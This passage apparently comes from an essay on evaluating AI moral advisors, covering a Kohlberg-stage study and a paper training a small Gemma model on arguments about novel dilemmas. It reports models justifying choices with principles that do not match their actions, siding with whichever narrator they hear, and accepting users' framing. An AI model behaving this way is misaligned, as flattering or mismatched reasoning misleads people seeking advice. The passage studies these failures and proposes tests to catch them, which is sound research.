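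Kasat and colleagues' most striking evidence is that some models justified their choices with high-stage principles but chose actions that fit lower stages better. This is less convincing than it sounds, because Kohlberg's stages are supposed to classify reasons, and people can defend the same action at any stage. It also isn't clear that a model should go through the stages a child does. A moral philosopher would probably score at the top on all six dilemmas too, without merely imitating moral reasoning. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that the highest stages resemble what companies train models to say, so high scores may reflect that overlap.

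If nearly every answer gets a passing score, the score can't distinguish good arguments from bad ones. It could also make an advisor look effective when its users have only picked up its vocabulary, much as the data analysts picked up their AI agent's arguments. If the nurse talked about "dignity" and "universal principles" after an hour with an advisor, a model might give her a high score because her language resembled a model's.

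#### Training a model on good arguments

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried to improve the moral judgement of a small version of Google's Gemma 4 by rewarding it for good arguments. They encoded 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables* and used a logic program to confirm that no action could satisfy both duties in each dilemma as encoded. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical theory and compared them in pairs. The training rewarded the arguments it chose.

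The model judged ordinary arguments reasonably well. It was given pairs of arguments written by people, with each pair shown in both orders. It picked the same argument both times in about two thirds of the pairs, and in those cases it agreed with human raters 78.5 percent of the time. Agreement was 93 percent when the raters strongly preferred one argument, but close to chance when they found the two almost equally good. An advisor would probably need the most help with these close cases.

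The table compares the model before and after training on moral tests that it hadn't trained on.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with the narrator whichever side of a conflict it heard | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

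Training made the model more consistent and more decisive. It used words like "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "though" less often. But it was about as sycophantic as before, accepted users' assumptions more readily, and understood fables slightly less well. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts takes the easiest premise, which is usually the one in the prompt.

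The experiment used only one small model, and a larger one might do better. The tests also rest on moral assumptions, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues point out. Each fable has only one accepted moral, and accepting the user's framing always counts as a failure, even when the user has described the situation correctly. The measure of sycophancy is harder to dispute because it uses both sides of the same conflict.

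These results suggest that an advisor could pass the test with different sets of questions by always building on what users told it at the start, which would lead them to the same judgement every time. Researchers could catch this by varying the user's story too. Marta might describe her brother as exhausted in one version and lazy in another, with the facts about their father unchanged. The researchers could then count how often the advisor asks why she sees her brother that way.
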